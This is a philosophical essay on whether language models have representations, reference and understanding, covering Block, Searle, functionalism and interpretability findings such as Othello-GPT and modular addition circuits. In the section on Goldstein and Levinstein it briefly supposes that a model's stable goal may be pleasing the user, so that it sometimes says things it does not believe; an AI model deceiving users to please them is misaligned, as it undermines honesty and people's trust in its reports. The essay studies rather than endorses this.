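On this account, a state must meet two requirements to be about something. First, it must carry information about that thing, possibly through a long chain. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned of it from others. Text by people who have handled coconuts gives a model a similar link to coconuts. Second, the state must have the function of carrying this information, which it gets from a history of selection. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped animals with hearts survive and reproduce. Functions also explain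 how a state can be wrong, because a state can fail to perform its function.

Their main argument that language models meet the second requirement is based on training on human preferences. If raters compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one, training would make the preferred answers more likely. Internal states that help the model produce true answers would then persist because they track the facts, so tracking the facts would become their function.

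They argue more tentatively that pre-training can sometimes have the same effect. People can express one fact in many sentences, so a model with limited capacity may predict text more efficiently by tracking the fact than by memorising the sentences. They think this is how Othello-GPT acquired its representation of the board, and they expect the argument to hold only in limited domains.

Probes and edits matter on this account because they can show which states carry information and whether the model uses them, but they cannot show that those states have the right history. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random weights happen to be identical to those of a trained one. They accept that the states of this "Swamp LLM" would at first be about nothing. Yet every probe and edit would give the same results on both models.

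Søgaard finds this kind of conclusion absurd. If a developer fine-tuned a model on human feedback and its weights did not change, the two versions would be identical, yet only one version's words would refer to things. If people then downloaded copies of both, some copies would understand language and others would not. A defender could answer that history often matters even when it leaves no physical trace, since a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. That answer is easier to accept for content than for understanding, and Coelho Mollo and Millière make their claim only about content.

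Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (issue dated 2023, published 2026), objects that human raters, rather than the world, select a model's states. Frogs that snapped at shadows went hungry, so the world selected the states that detect flies. A rater judges text against her own beliefs, and only her score reaches the model, so the contact with the world is the rater's and not the model's. Cojocariu adds that a frog's fly detector stops responding when the fly leaves, while a model's states for "fire" derive from fires that other people saw and don't respond to any fire burning now.

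He illustrates this with settlers on Mars who bring a language model trained on Earth. Their use of the word "outside" soon changes, because going outside is now deadly. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' own writing.

The example shows that such a model depends on text for information about the world, but not that its states aren't about anything. A person who had never heard of conditions on Mars might give the same advice, and we would call it false, not meaningless. The point about raters is more damaging, because raters reward answers they believe. If they share a false belief, training selects for that belief rather than the truth. So their ratings give a model the function of tracking the facts only to the extent that raters check the facts or already know them.

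In a later blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention newer robot-control models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects perception and action with success in the world. Selection in such systems can depend partly on actual outcomes. This would answer the complaint about raters, but not Cojocariu's broader view that grounding begins with an organism's own encounters with things that matter to it. He already accepts that language models mirror the structure of the world, and compares them to maps copied from other maps. If he is right, more evidence of this mirroring would not show that the models are grounded.

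### Chains of use and networks of inference

Other philosophers think that words can refer without any special structure or training. A man is called James because someone gave him that name and other people picked it up, not because he fits a description. On an account that goes back to the philosopher Saul Kripke, later speakers refer to James because their use of the name descends from that first use, even if they know almost nothing about him.

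Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models Refer?* (2023), defend a view of this kind for language models, whose words descend from those of the people who wrote the training text. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), take a similar approach to AI systems without explicitly discussing language models. According to Søgaard, the factors they list for a system that estimates risk include the training cases, the labels people gave them and the procedure that corrects the system's mistakes. On such a view, the octopus's signal for "coconut" could refer to coconuts after all, because the octopus picked it up from A and B.

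Søgaard thinks this account is too permissive, because it would include a model that has learned only that capital letters often follow full stops. He also imagines two models with the same training data that both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because of "slams" and the other because of "Benny". The account doesn't distinguish between them, although an experiment on their activations could. These are good objections to a theory of understanding but weaker ones to a theory of reference, because people also refer to things they hardly understand.

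In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning doesn't require reference, because many meaningful words have no identifiable referent and a word can get its meaning from its relations to other words. For example, anyone who knows what follows from "A and B", and what "A and B" follows from, knows what "and" means. Experiments that edit a model's internal representations, such as swapping France for China inside Claude, test such relations directly.

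Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this account for words like "and" but not for words that stand for things. They cite an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry leads only to more Chinese words. The learner could work out many relations among the words and still not know which one means "horse".

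### Which accounts need the evidence

Søgaard sorts the debate into five standard positions and adds a sixth of his own. Defenders of these positions should give quite different weight to the experiments on activations.

| Position | Defenders, according to Søgaard | What probes and edits can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Models have syntax only | Searle; Bender and Koller | Beside the point: further structure is still only form |
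| Inferential meaning only | Piantadosi and Hill | Close to decisive about meaning, silent about reference |
| Reference through internal structure | Søgaard's earlier work | Decisive if they can rule out a mere match with text |
| Reference through chains of use | Mandelkern and Linzen; Cappelen and Dever | Beside the point |
| Reference only for models trained on human feedback | Butlin; Coelho Mollo and Millière | Partial: training history matters too |
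| Reference through both structure and outside causes | Søgaard | Partial: more important for some words than for others |

The fifth position doesn't quite fit Coelho Mollo and Millière's revised paper, because they now argue that pre-training alone can be enough. Søgaard suspects that people who hold the first position really hold the second. He thinks it would be odd to deny language models inferential meaning, because they draw many inferences they cannot have memorised.

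Søgaard's argument for reference through structure is that independent systems develop the same layout. Researchers can match the word vectors of one language to those of another with little or no help from a dictionary, because the two sets are arranged similarly. They have also matched vectors from language models to vectors from image models. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only inferential meaning. He calls the result *weak* reference because it connects words to another representation of the world, not to the world itself.

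However, a layout that came entirely from patterns of word use could align just as well if those patterns mirror the world. Søgaard thinks that models already satisfy Shea's conditions for exploitation, partly because models with better-matching layouts tend to perform better. Williams considers this an open question that needs further experiments. His caution seems right, because a correlation across models does not show whether performance improves because the layout matches the world or because it matches text.

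Søgaard's sixth position allows different words to refer in different ways. A colour word might refer because of its place in an internal structure, and a person's name because of the chain of people who have used it. If so, editing experiments could provide a good deal of evidence about whether a model's "turquoise" refers to a colour, but very little about whether its "James" refers to James.

An internal state may be about something in the world that people have no word for. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's unusual training could lead it to track features that do not match human concepts. A probe trained on human labels might then match the state to the nearest familiar concept and mislead researchers about its content.

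They also insist that having content requires much less than understanding does. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex represent the edges of objects but do not understand or know anything about edges.

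## The functionalist case for calling it understanding

A state that represents edges does not understand edges, so understanding must take something more than content. Functionalists look for it in what a system does with its internal states. Their case for saying that some language models understand runs as follows:

1. To understand something is to have internal states that do a certain job, such as connecting pieces of information and guiding what one infers, says and does.
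2. Experiments show that states inside some language models do this job.
3. It makes no difference what the states are made of.
4. Those models therefore understand some things, and anyone who withholds the word because they run on silicon is prejudiced.

The first premise applies functionalism's general view of mental states to understanding. To describe the role that matters for understanding, Beckmann and Queloz start from an idea many epistemologists accept, that to understand is to grasp how things are connected. Someone who grasps these connections can handle unfamiliar cases and work out what would have happened if things had been different.

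For the claim about material, functionalists usually turn to Hilary Putnam, who asked in *The nature of mental states* (1975) whether pains are brain states. He argued that anyone who says yes must say the same about every other psychological state. But if a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry, and hunger has a different physical and chemical basis in each, then hunger cannot be one particular kind of brain state. The lecture notes *Putnam on identity theory* call this an argument from multiple realisability, because different physical states can realise the same mental state.

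Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), illustrates the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. It has two internal states, S₁ and S₂:

| Coin | In state S₁ | In state S₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel (5 cents) | Give nothing, go to S₂ | Give a Coke, go to S₁ |
| Dime (10 cents) | Give a Coke, stay in S₁ | Give a Coke and a nickel, go to S₁ |

The table fully defines S₂ as a functional state. S₂ is whatever state the machine is in after someone has put in one nickel towards a drink. A lever, an electrical relay or a clerk with a notebook could all play this role. Nobody thinks a Coke machine wants a nickel, but functionalists define people's mental states the same way, with a far more complicated table.

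If understanding is nothing more than a role, the material a state is made of matters only if it prevents the state from playing that role. Anyone who accepts the first premise will therefore find the third hard to deny. The third premise is much weaker without the first. Putnam's octopus example suggests that minds do not need one particular kind of brain, but octopuses and mammals are both alive and have neurons. Someone could accept everything Putnam observed about the octopus and still hold that minds need living neurons.

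### The charge of chauvinism

The usual word for this prejudice is "chauvinism". Block reports that functionalists accuse the theory that mental states are brain states of chauvinism, because it "withholds mental properties from systems that in fact have them." In a later paper, *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagines that people meet Martians, trade with them and enjoy their films, then discover that Martian minds process information quite differently from human ones. He writes that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf have brought the term into the debate about language models, using "mechanistic chauvinism" for the habit of dismissing a model's way of solving a problem because people solve it differently.

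Block's definition includes the words "in fact", so a theory is chauvinist only if the systems it excludes really have the property. The charge of chauvinism therefore cannot help to show that a language model understands, because it is justified only once that has been shown on other grounds.

Block also names the opposite mistake, "liberalism", which is to ascribe mental states to things that lack them. He gives a toy theory on which pain is caused by skin damage and causes both worry and a cry of "ouch", while worry causes a wrinkled brow. To turn this into a functional definition, he replaces "pain" and "worry" with variables:

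x is in pain if and only if there are states F₁ and F₂ such that skin damage causes F₁, F₁ causes "ouch" and F₂, F₂ causes a wrinkled brow, and x is in F₁.

An engineer could easily build a device with artificial skin, a movable brow and a recorded "ouch" that meets this definition but feels nothing. Similarly, if a functional definition of understanding lists few enough functions, almost any structured device will meet it. The functionalist case therefore depends heavily on which functions the definition includes.

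### A machine with every answer stored

Someone might try to avoid these difficulties by judging a system only by how well it converses, but Block describes a machine that would pass any such test. Because a person can type only so much in an hour, there are finitely many possible hour-long typed conversations. An enormous team of programmers lists every one in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A judge types sentence A. The machine finds every listed conversation that begins with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

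Although the machine would reply sensibly to anything, Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the wit in its replies comes from its programmers. He compares the machine to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board.

No one could build this machine. If the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each of ten turns, the programmers would have to prepare 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, replies for the last turn alone. Block needs the machine to be possible only in principle, because he wants to refute the view that the ability to respond sensibly is by itself enough for intelligence. He allows that Martians could be intelligent with internal processes quite different from ours, but he holds that some kinds of processing rule out intelligence, including looking up stored answers.

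A functionalist can agree about this machine, because nothing inside it connects one piece of information to another. But a functionalist who agrees has to look inside a language model before saying that it understands. This is why probes and interventions are useful to the functionalist case, and why high scores on conversation or examinations could not replace them.

Real models store some answers and work out others. Beckmann and Queloz describe a study by Merullo and others that partly separated the two. Small changes to some of a model's weights make its predictions worse on many kinds of input, while other weights matter only for a few inputs. When the researchers removed the more specialised components, the model became much worse at reciting text word for word and at answering factual questions from memory. It could still reason logically and answer questions about a passage it had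 been given nearly as well as before. A language model is therefore not just a giant table of answers, though any particular correct answer may have been stored rather than worked out.

### A nation that acts as a brain

In another thought experiment, aimed at functionalism itself, Block imagines that the government of China organises its people, then about a billion, to simulate one person's mind for an hour. Each citizen has a two-way radio and a single rule to follow. For example, when satellites display the letter G and input 17 arrives, a citizen sends output 191 and changes the display to M. The radios connect the population to an artificial body. If the rules match a particular person's functional organisation, the whole system will react as that person would, and would also have reacted correctly to inputs it never receives.

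Functionalists seem committed to saying that this system has the person's mental states. Block finds that hard to believe, especially for states that feel like something, such as pain. He does not think the intuition settles the matter, since intuitions about minds are unreliable and brain tissue also seems an unlikely source of experience. But we know from our own case that brains can have experiences, and we don't know that about crowds. He adds that when the artificial body winces, the best explanation is that its organisers set it up to mimic people.

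That last point also applies to language models. Developers train them on human writing, so a model's statement that it understands something is poor evidence that it does. This is a weaker objection to evidence from activations, because nobody trained Othello-GPT to imitate a player's mental picture of the board.

Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports that Paul and Patricia Churchland replied to the argument by calculating that it would take at least 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ participants to represent the complexity of a mind adequately. If they are right, a billion people could not represent a mind, and our intuitions about a billion people are weak evidence about a system that could.

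Even if Block's intuition is sound, it counts mainly against functionalist accounts of feeling. Suppose the population reproduced the organisation of a doctor's mind and could explain how a disease works, predict its course and say what would change if a patient had one kidney. Unless understanding has to feel like something, it is much less obvious that this system lacks understanding of the disease than that it lacks feeling.

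### Three tiers of understanding

Whether anything in a language model does the job of understanding depends on how demanding the job is. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding, each harder to achieve than the last. The experiments they cite for each kind suggest what sort of evidence it needs:

| Tier | What the model does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Brings many appearances of one thing under a single internal feature | The feature responds to the thing in all its forms, responds most strongly to it alone, and affects the output |
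| State of the world | Connects features as facts connect things, and updates the connections when the facts change | Readable states that follow the changes, and edits that alter the output to match |
| Principled | Replaces many stored facts with one rule that produces them | A mechanism that researchers can take apart, that handles new cases and on which the model depends |

Their main example of conceptual understanding is a feature that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including descriptions that did not name the bridge, and for pictures of it. Other bridges activated the feature only weakly. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

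The range of inputs is impressive. The edit is weaker evidence, because setting a feature to ten times its normal maximum puts the model in a state it never normally enters. The swaps of Spanish for French in a later Claude model are better evidence of ordinary use, because they exchanged amounts already present in the activations.

Beckmann and Queloz rely mainly on Othello-GPT as evidence that a model can understand the state of the world. Besides the edits, they cite a result from Li's team, who measured how much each square of the internal board contributed to the network's top-ranked move. In the network trained on random games, only the squares that made the move legal contributed much, while in the one trained on championship games, distant squares contributed too. Beckmann and Queloz read this as a sign that the second network takes in the board as a connected whole, as an expert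 does.

They may be right, but the championship network also made illegal moves 5% of the time and did badly on tests of telling positions apart. A network with an inaccurate representation of the board might also respond to squares irrelevant to the move. To distinguish between these explanations, one would have to check whether the distant squares affect the choice in ways that make strategic sense.

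### From a table of sums to a rule

The best case for principled understanding comes from a very small transformer that Neel Nanda and others trained to add numbers around a loop of 113 positions. Beckmann and Queloz describe it in detail. On this loop, the sum of 55 and 71 is 126 − 113 = 13, much as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network saw only some of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums in training and was never given the rule.

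The network soon got every training example right but did badly on the rest, as one would expect if it had stored the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Nobody could have detected this change from its answers to the training examples, which were right both before and after. It was as if Block's machine had gradually turned into something else while giving the same replies.

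The researchers then worked out what the network was doing. It turns each number n into an angle, 2πkn/113, where k is a whole number, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It combines the angles A and B for the two numbers with rules from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Finally it gives every possible answer c a score that depends on

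cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

For 55 + 71 and c = 13, a + b − c is 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1, its maximum. The sum wraps around automatically because a full turn of a circle returns to the start. With k = 1, however, the wrong answer 12 gets a cosine of about 0.998, which is hardly lower. Larger values of k separate neighbouring numbers better but give high scores to some numbers further away. The network therefore adds up the results for five values of k, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

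To check this account, the researchers removed the circular mechanism at various points in training and measured how well the network did without it. They also tested the mechanism alone, with everything else removed. The mechanism had been forming gradually while the network still relied on stored answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped only when training, which penalised large weights, cleared away the stored answers.

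Beckmann and Queloz argue that the finished circuit meets most of the conditions that epistemologists set for explanatory understanding. It relies on true geometric relations, brings thousands of facts under one principle, and gives correct answers to new sums. The fact that people don't add this way is not a reasonable objection. But the network can use this principle only to add. It cannot subtract, work out sums on a loop of 114, or recognize that clocks work the same way, all of which most people would expect from a child who understood the rule.

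Beckmann and Queloz call this kind of understanding *crystallised*, because it was fixed in training. *Fluid* understanding is the ability to find a new principle while solving a problem. They doubted that language models had much of it, partly because models did poorly on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Newer models do far better on such puzzles, so that evidence is out of date. But we can't tell from a score how a model finds the rules, and nobody has worked out that process in detail, as Nanda's team did for the sums.

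### Many mechanisms at once

In larger models, a mechanism that deserves to be called understanding usually works alongside others that do not. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the sum at about 92 while another computes the last digit, 5, and together they give 95. Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" and compare its output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and rarely consult each other.

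In a study of how models handle syllogisms, researchers found a circuit that follows the logical form correctly, along with other mechanisms that respond to whether the statements are plausible. Models are less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument about apples and fruit. The logical circuit is present in both cases, but the other mechanisms sometimes determine the answer.

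People reason this way too, and psychologists have documented how often believable conclusions mislead us. But Beckmann and Queloz think a person can also notice that a shortcut is misleading her, override it, and try to explain more with fewer principles. They see little sign that models do this, at least inside the network. So the evidence shows that parts of the job get done in some models, some of the time, but for a functionalist who thinks the job includes determining the answer, it does not yet show that the whole job gets done reliably.

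### Dominoes, proofs and Bohr's atom

Gupta and Pruthi raise a different objection. They argue that having a world model is not enough for understanding, though they do not deny that AI systems can understand. Their three examples come from the philosophy of science and mathematics.

The first is Hofstadter's domino computer, which tests whether a number is prime. Each domino springs back up shortly after it falls, so signals can travel along the rows repeatedly, split, join and run in loops. To test a number, someone places that many dominoes end to end in an input row and tips the first. Loops in the network check whether 2, 3, 5 and so on divide the number. A signal runs down a row called the divisor stretch if one of them does, or down another called the prime stretch if none does.

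When the number is 641, an observer who tracks only the dominoes can explain why the divisor stretch stayed up, by tracing the physical history back from neighbour to neighbour. Someone who answers "because 641 is prime" can also predict, without following any dominoes, that the stretch will stay up for 643 and fall for 642, and that the same will hold for a machine with a completely different layout.

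Gupta and Pruthi raise two objections to the reply that "641 is prime" could itself be a tracked state. If a world model may contain any abstraction, a defender can fill every gap by adding another state, so no failure could count against the theory. The theory also stops explaining anything, because its defender has already built the understanding into the states.

The first answer does not apply to states that researchers discover in a network. Suppose researchers trained a network to predict which dominoes fall and found a direction in its activations that separated primes from other numbers. They could give the network 641, edit its activations along that direction, and see whether it now predicted a signal in the divisor stretch and none in the prime stretch. The edit might not have this effect, so the claim that the network uses the direction to represent primality could be refuted.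 A network has already formed one abstraction that nobody put there, the rule for modular addition.

Their second answer is stronger. If the network did represent primality, that concept and its connections would explain the network's understanding, and calling them a world model would add little.

The domino computer is also a problem for a simple functionalism that treats any readable, usable state as understanding. The signal in the prime stretch occurs exactly when the number is prime. An observer can read it, and the machine can use it to set off further processes. Yet nobody thinks that the dominoes understand what a prime number is. To count as understanding, the signal would also have to connect with much more, such as factors, other numbers and other ways of testing for primes.

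The second example is Henri Poincaré's distinction between checking a proof and understanding it. Some readers are satisfied once they confirm that each step follows from the one before. Most also want to know why the steps come in that order, and until they know, the proof seems to them "engendered by caprice."

Gupta and Pruthi illustrate this with Don Zagier's famous one-sentence proof that any prime which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For a prime p, Zagier considers all the triples of positive whole numbers that satisfy

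x² + 4yz = p

For p = 13 there are three triples: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). He gives a complicated rule that pairs the triples and always leaves exactly one over, so the number of triples must be odd. Here it pairs the last two and leaves (1, 1, 3). He then pairs them in a much simpler way, by swapping y and z. Since the number is odd, at least one triple must again be left over, and a triple that the swap leaves unchanged has y = z. Here it is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 4 × 1² = 3² + 2².

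Anyone who can do the algebra can confirm every line of this proof. Many mathematicians have done so and still felt they did not understand it, because they could not see why anyone would think of those triples or that rule. A system that tracked the proof as a series of logical states would be in the same position. Someone who understands the proof can pick out the crucial step, explain why it is natural, and summarise the strategy, which is to count one set in two ways.

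The third example is Karl Popper's account of what it takes to understand a physical theory. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, electrons can occupy only certain orbits. When one jumps from an outer orbit to an inner one, the atom gives off light of frequency f, where

hf = E(outer) − E(inner)

and h is Planck's constant. One could simulate this perfectly and find it bizarre. Bohr introduced the fixed orbits because heated elements give off light only at certain sharp frequencies, which physicists could not explain if electrons could orbit at any distance. Popper held that someone who does not know about this problem has not understood the theory as a solution to it.

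These examples show that we cannot infer understanding directly from an accurate internal map, as Ng did with Othello-GPT. They show less about large language models, which were trained on text about Bohr's problem and can explain why he needed the orbits. A model could explain a famous theory or proof well from memory, so a more informative test would be to ask for the key step in a proof that is new to the model, and then look for the mechanism that found that step.

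### Beliefs without settled aims

Understanding also guides what people do. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. On their account, a system that has these needs both internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act on those representations.

They think the evidence for representations is strong. They argue that language models meet five conditions taken from competing philosophical theories: that internal states carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support ordinary patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection. One of their better pieces of evidence is a 2024 study by Shai and others, who trained transformers on symbols produced by a process with hidden states. The residual stream came to encode how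 probable each hidden state was, given the symbols so far, even when the correct probabilities formed an intricate fractal pattern. The networks were trained only on the symbols, so this supports the idea that a system can learn about the source of a text by learning to predict it.

Some of their other evidence is weaker than they suggest. They cite the maps recovered from Llama-2 as evidence of more than statistical association, and the arrangement of colour words as an example of mirrored structure. But simple word statistics reproduce a large part of both results.

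Goldstein and Levinstein reach no verdict on whether language models have dispositions to act. On one influential view, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Agents built on language models seem to fit this description when they break a programming task into steps, write the code, run the tests and change the plan after a failure. But their goals come from the user's instructions, and a small change in the wording of a prompt can lead to quite different behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

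They suggest two ways to answer it. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, one that wants to win at chess and another that wants to write a good poem. Or perhaps a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the variety, and the model sometimes says things it does not believe. The second suggestion needs evidence from the model's internals, because almost any inconsistent behavior would fit it.

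If part of the function of understanding is to guide action consistently across situations, the functionalist argument has the same gap. Goldstein and Levinstein also note that many of their conditions come in degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner meets some of them slightly. Language models meet them to a much higher degree, but a functionalist still has to say what degree is enough, and experiments on activations will not determine that threshold.

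### Who is open to the charge

It is fair to accuse someone of prejudice if they agree that a model's internal states do everything understanding requires, but refuse to call it understanding only because the model is made of silicon. They would have to say the same about Block's Martians if the Martians were made of silicon too. The accusation is also fair if someone says a network does not grasp addition because it computes with circles instead of carrying digits as people do. This differs from human thinking, but the difference has not been shown to be a defect.

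It is unfair to people who doubt that models perform the function of understanding. Those who point out that a model's logical circuit can be overridden by plausibility, or that its behaviour shifts with the wording of a prompt, have named a specific shortcoming. A simple check is whether they would hold the same shortcoming against a person, as teachers do when a pupil can recite a rule but cannot use it.

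The charge also does not apply to those who think that what a state means depends on its history. Block points out that functionalists themselves have to account for history. An exact duplicate of a man, created this morning, would have the same functional organisation but would not remember the man's bar mitzvah, because the duplicate never had one. Block therefore restricts functionalism to states that depend only on what is inside the person. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise distinguish a trained model from an accidental copy with identical weights, even though both run on silicon.

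People who believe that understanding requires felt experience reject the first premise, and their objection need not be about silicon either. Block, for example, came to doubt functionalism by imagining a system made up of a billion human beings. Searle is harder to classify, because he thinks that no program could be enough for understanding but that something about the biology of brains is enough.

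## Searle's reply that structure does not turn syntax into semantics

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. People can tell that he did not eat it, although the story never mentions this. Schank's programs could give the same answer because his team had supplied them with information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that they understood nothing, and that no computer could understand anything merely by running a program.

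### The Chinese room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing he cannot read. People outside pass in two more batches, along with rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another and for sending symbols back. The rules identify each symbol only by its shape. Searle does not know that the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, or that they call his replies answers. Eventually the rules and his skill at following them become so good that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's.

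The same people also give him stories and questions in English. His answers in the two languages are equally good, but he understands the English and not a word of the Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same rules would have nothing that he lacks, so it would not understand Chinese either. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands French less well than English and German less well than French. But he claims that the computer's understanding is zero, not partial like his understanding of German.

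Searle called his target *strong AI*, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states. He had no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind. Ten years later, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, put the argument into premises:

1. Computer programs are formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
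3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

Searle's first premise is that a program is defined by its syntax. The same program can run on any suitable hardware, and its symbols can stand for whatever the user likes. The second premise is that people's thoughts are about things. The Chinese room is meant to support the third, that syntax alone is not enough for semantics. The dispute over probes and edits is about this third premise, because a follower of Searle sees a map inside a language model as more syntax.

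### Memorised rules, cameras and water pipes

The most common reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, and that the man is only one part of it, along with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Some defenders say that a separate subsystem in his head would understand it. Searle replies that the man's English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle comes after which. He adds that if turning inputs into outputs were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

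Others suggested putting the computer in a robot, with a camera to see and motors to move its limbs. Searle points out that they have already given up the idea that understanding is only a matter of handling symbols, because they are adding causal links to the world. He also thinks it would not help. If he were inside the robot, some of the Chinese symbols he received would come from the camera, and some of those he sent out would move the legs. He would know none of this, and to him they would just be more symbols.

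Another proposal was to simulate every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines the man operating a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and turning valves as the program directs until the answer comes out. In Searle's view, neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet. He argues that the simulation copies only the pattern of the firings and leaves out whatever it is about neurons that produces understanding.

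Searle conceded that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be reasonable to assume it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he argued that we would drop the assumption once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour.

### The Chinese gym

Some people thought neural networks were an exception, because they consist of many simple units that pass numbers to one another in parallel. Searle answered with the Chinese gym, a hall full of men who speak only English and who each do the work of part of a network. With the right adjustments, they could together answer Chinese questions correctly, though none of them knows a word of the language. Searle added that one man working step by step can carry out any computation that many can carry out in parallel, so the man in the original room could run the network by himself.

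This applies to transformers as well. A transformer needs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight to produce one token. The man could run Karvonen's chess network, which has 50 million weights, if he knew arithmetic, even if he knew no chess. At one operation per second, he would produce about one character every three years.

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied to Searle in the same issue of *Scientific American*. In *Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990), they pointed out that no neuron understands English either, although a whole brain does. They calculated that a gym on the scale of a human brain would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the populations of 10,000 Earths. They thought that if someone did build such a system, with its pathways modelled faithfully on a brain's, the default assumption should be that it would think.

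They went further and claimed that the Chinese room does not threaten neural networks, because networks transform vectors and need not handle symbols by rules. This seems too quick, since a computer that runs a network does follow rules, for multiplying and adding. But those rules contain no facts about Chinese or chess, whereas Schank's programs contained facts about restaurants that their programmers had written in.

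### An Othello board in the ledger

Searle's examples don't include a structure that someone could find in the room and test, but we can add one to apply his argument to Othello-GPT. Suppose the slips of paper coming under the door are Othello moves, written in symbols the man does not recognise. The rule book tells him to keep a ledger page with 64 cells, each blank or containing a cross or a ring. After each slip he changes certain marks, then uses the marks to look up a reply. His replies are always legal moves.

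A researcher photographs the page after each move and works out that the crosses correspond to black discs and the rings to white ones, which gives her a probe. In the next game Black opens with C5, and while the man is looking away she changes the cross for D5 to a ring, the same edit as in the Othello-GPT example. His rules now allow exactly the symbols for the moves that are legal on the altered board. She has shown that the page records the position and that his replies depend on this record. The man has not noticed the change, and if she asked him about Othello he would not know what she meant.

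A follower of Searle can therefore accept that the board state can be read from Othello-GPT's activations and that the model uses it widely and reliably. She needs to deny only that the symbols are about anything and that having them amounts to understanding. Searle wrote that the only power symbols have, as symbols, is to cause the next step in the program. On his view, the edits to Othello-GPT demonstrate only that power.

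Othello is an awkward example for Searle, though. After enough games, the man might notice that marks change when they lie in a straight line between two marks of the other kind. He would then know how to play Othello without knowing its name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt about whether someone who memorised the program for Turing's paper chess machine would know how to play chess. A person can learn a game from its form alone, but nobody could learn from the shape of a Chinese character that it means "hamburger". The man would be less likely to learn Othello if his rule book consisted of a transformer's arithmetic, because he would see only long columns of numbers. So whether he stays ignorant depends partly on how the rules are written. Searle's argument has more force against the map recovered from Llama-2, because place names refer to places.

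Searle published both papers decades before anyone probed a language model, so the ledger extends his argument to Othello-GPT rather than reporting what he said about it. Bender and Koller's octopus argument implies the same reply without addressing particular findings. According to Søgaard, however, Bender and Koller, like Landgrebe and Smith, also claimed that language models cannot form world models. That claim is empirical, and the experiments count against it unless its defenders mean something more demanding by "world model", as Søgaard suspects they do.

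Marcus responded directly to a probing result, Gurnee and Tegmark's map. But he complained that they had found correlates of space, not a causal, semantic model of it, and intervening on the model could answer the causal part of that complaint. Cojocariu comes closer to Searle's reply, because he accepts that language models mirror the world but denies that they are grounded. However, he argues from a model's lack of contact with the world, not from the formal character of programs.

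### Who supplies the word "board"

The researcher in the ledger example decided to call the marks a board, and the man had no part in that decision. Searle uses a similar case to argue that meanings always come from outside. He imagines that the man gets bored and decides to treat the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while someone looking through the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. Searle argues that there is no limit to such interpretations, so the symbols have no meaning of their own. In his earlier paper he wrote that any intentionality (aboutness) a computer seems to have exists only in the minds of its programmers and users.

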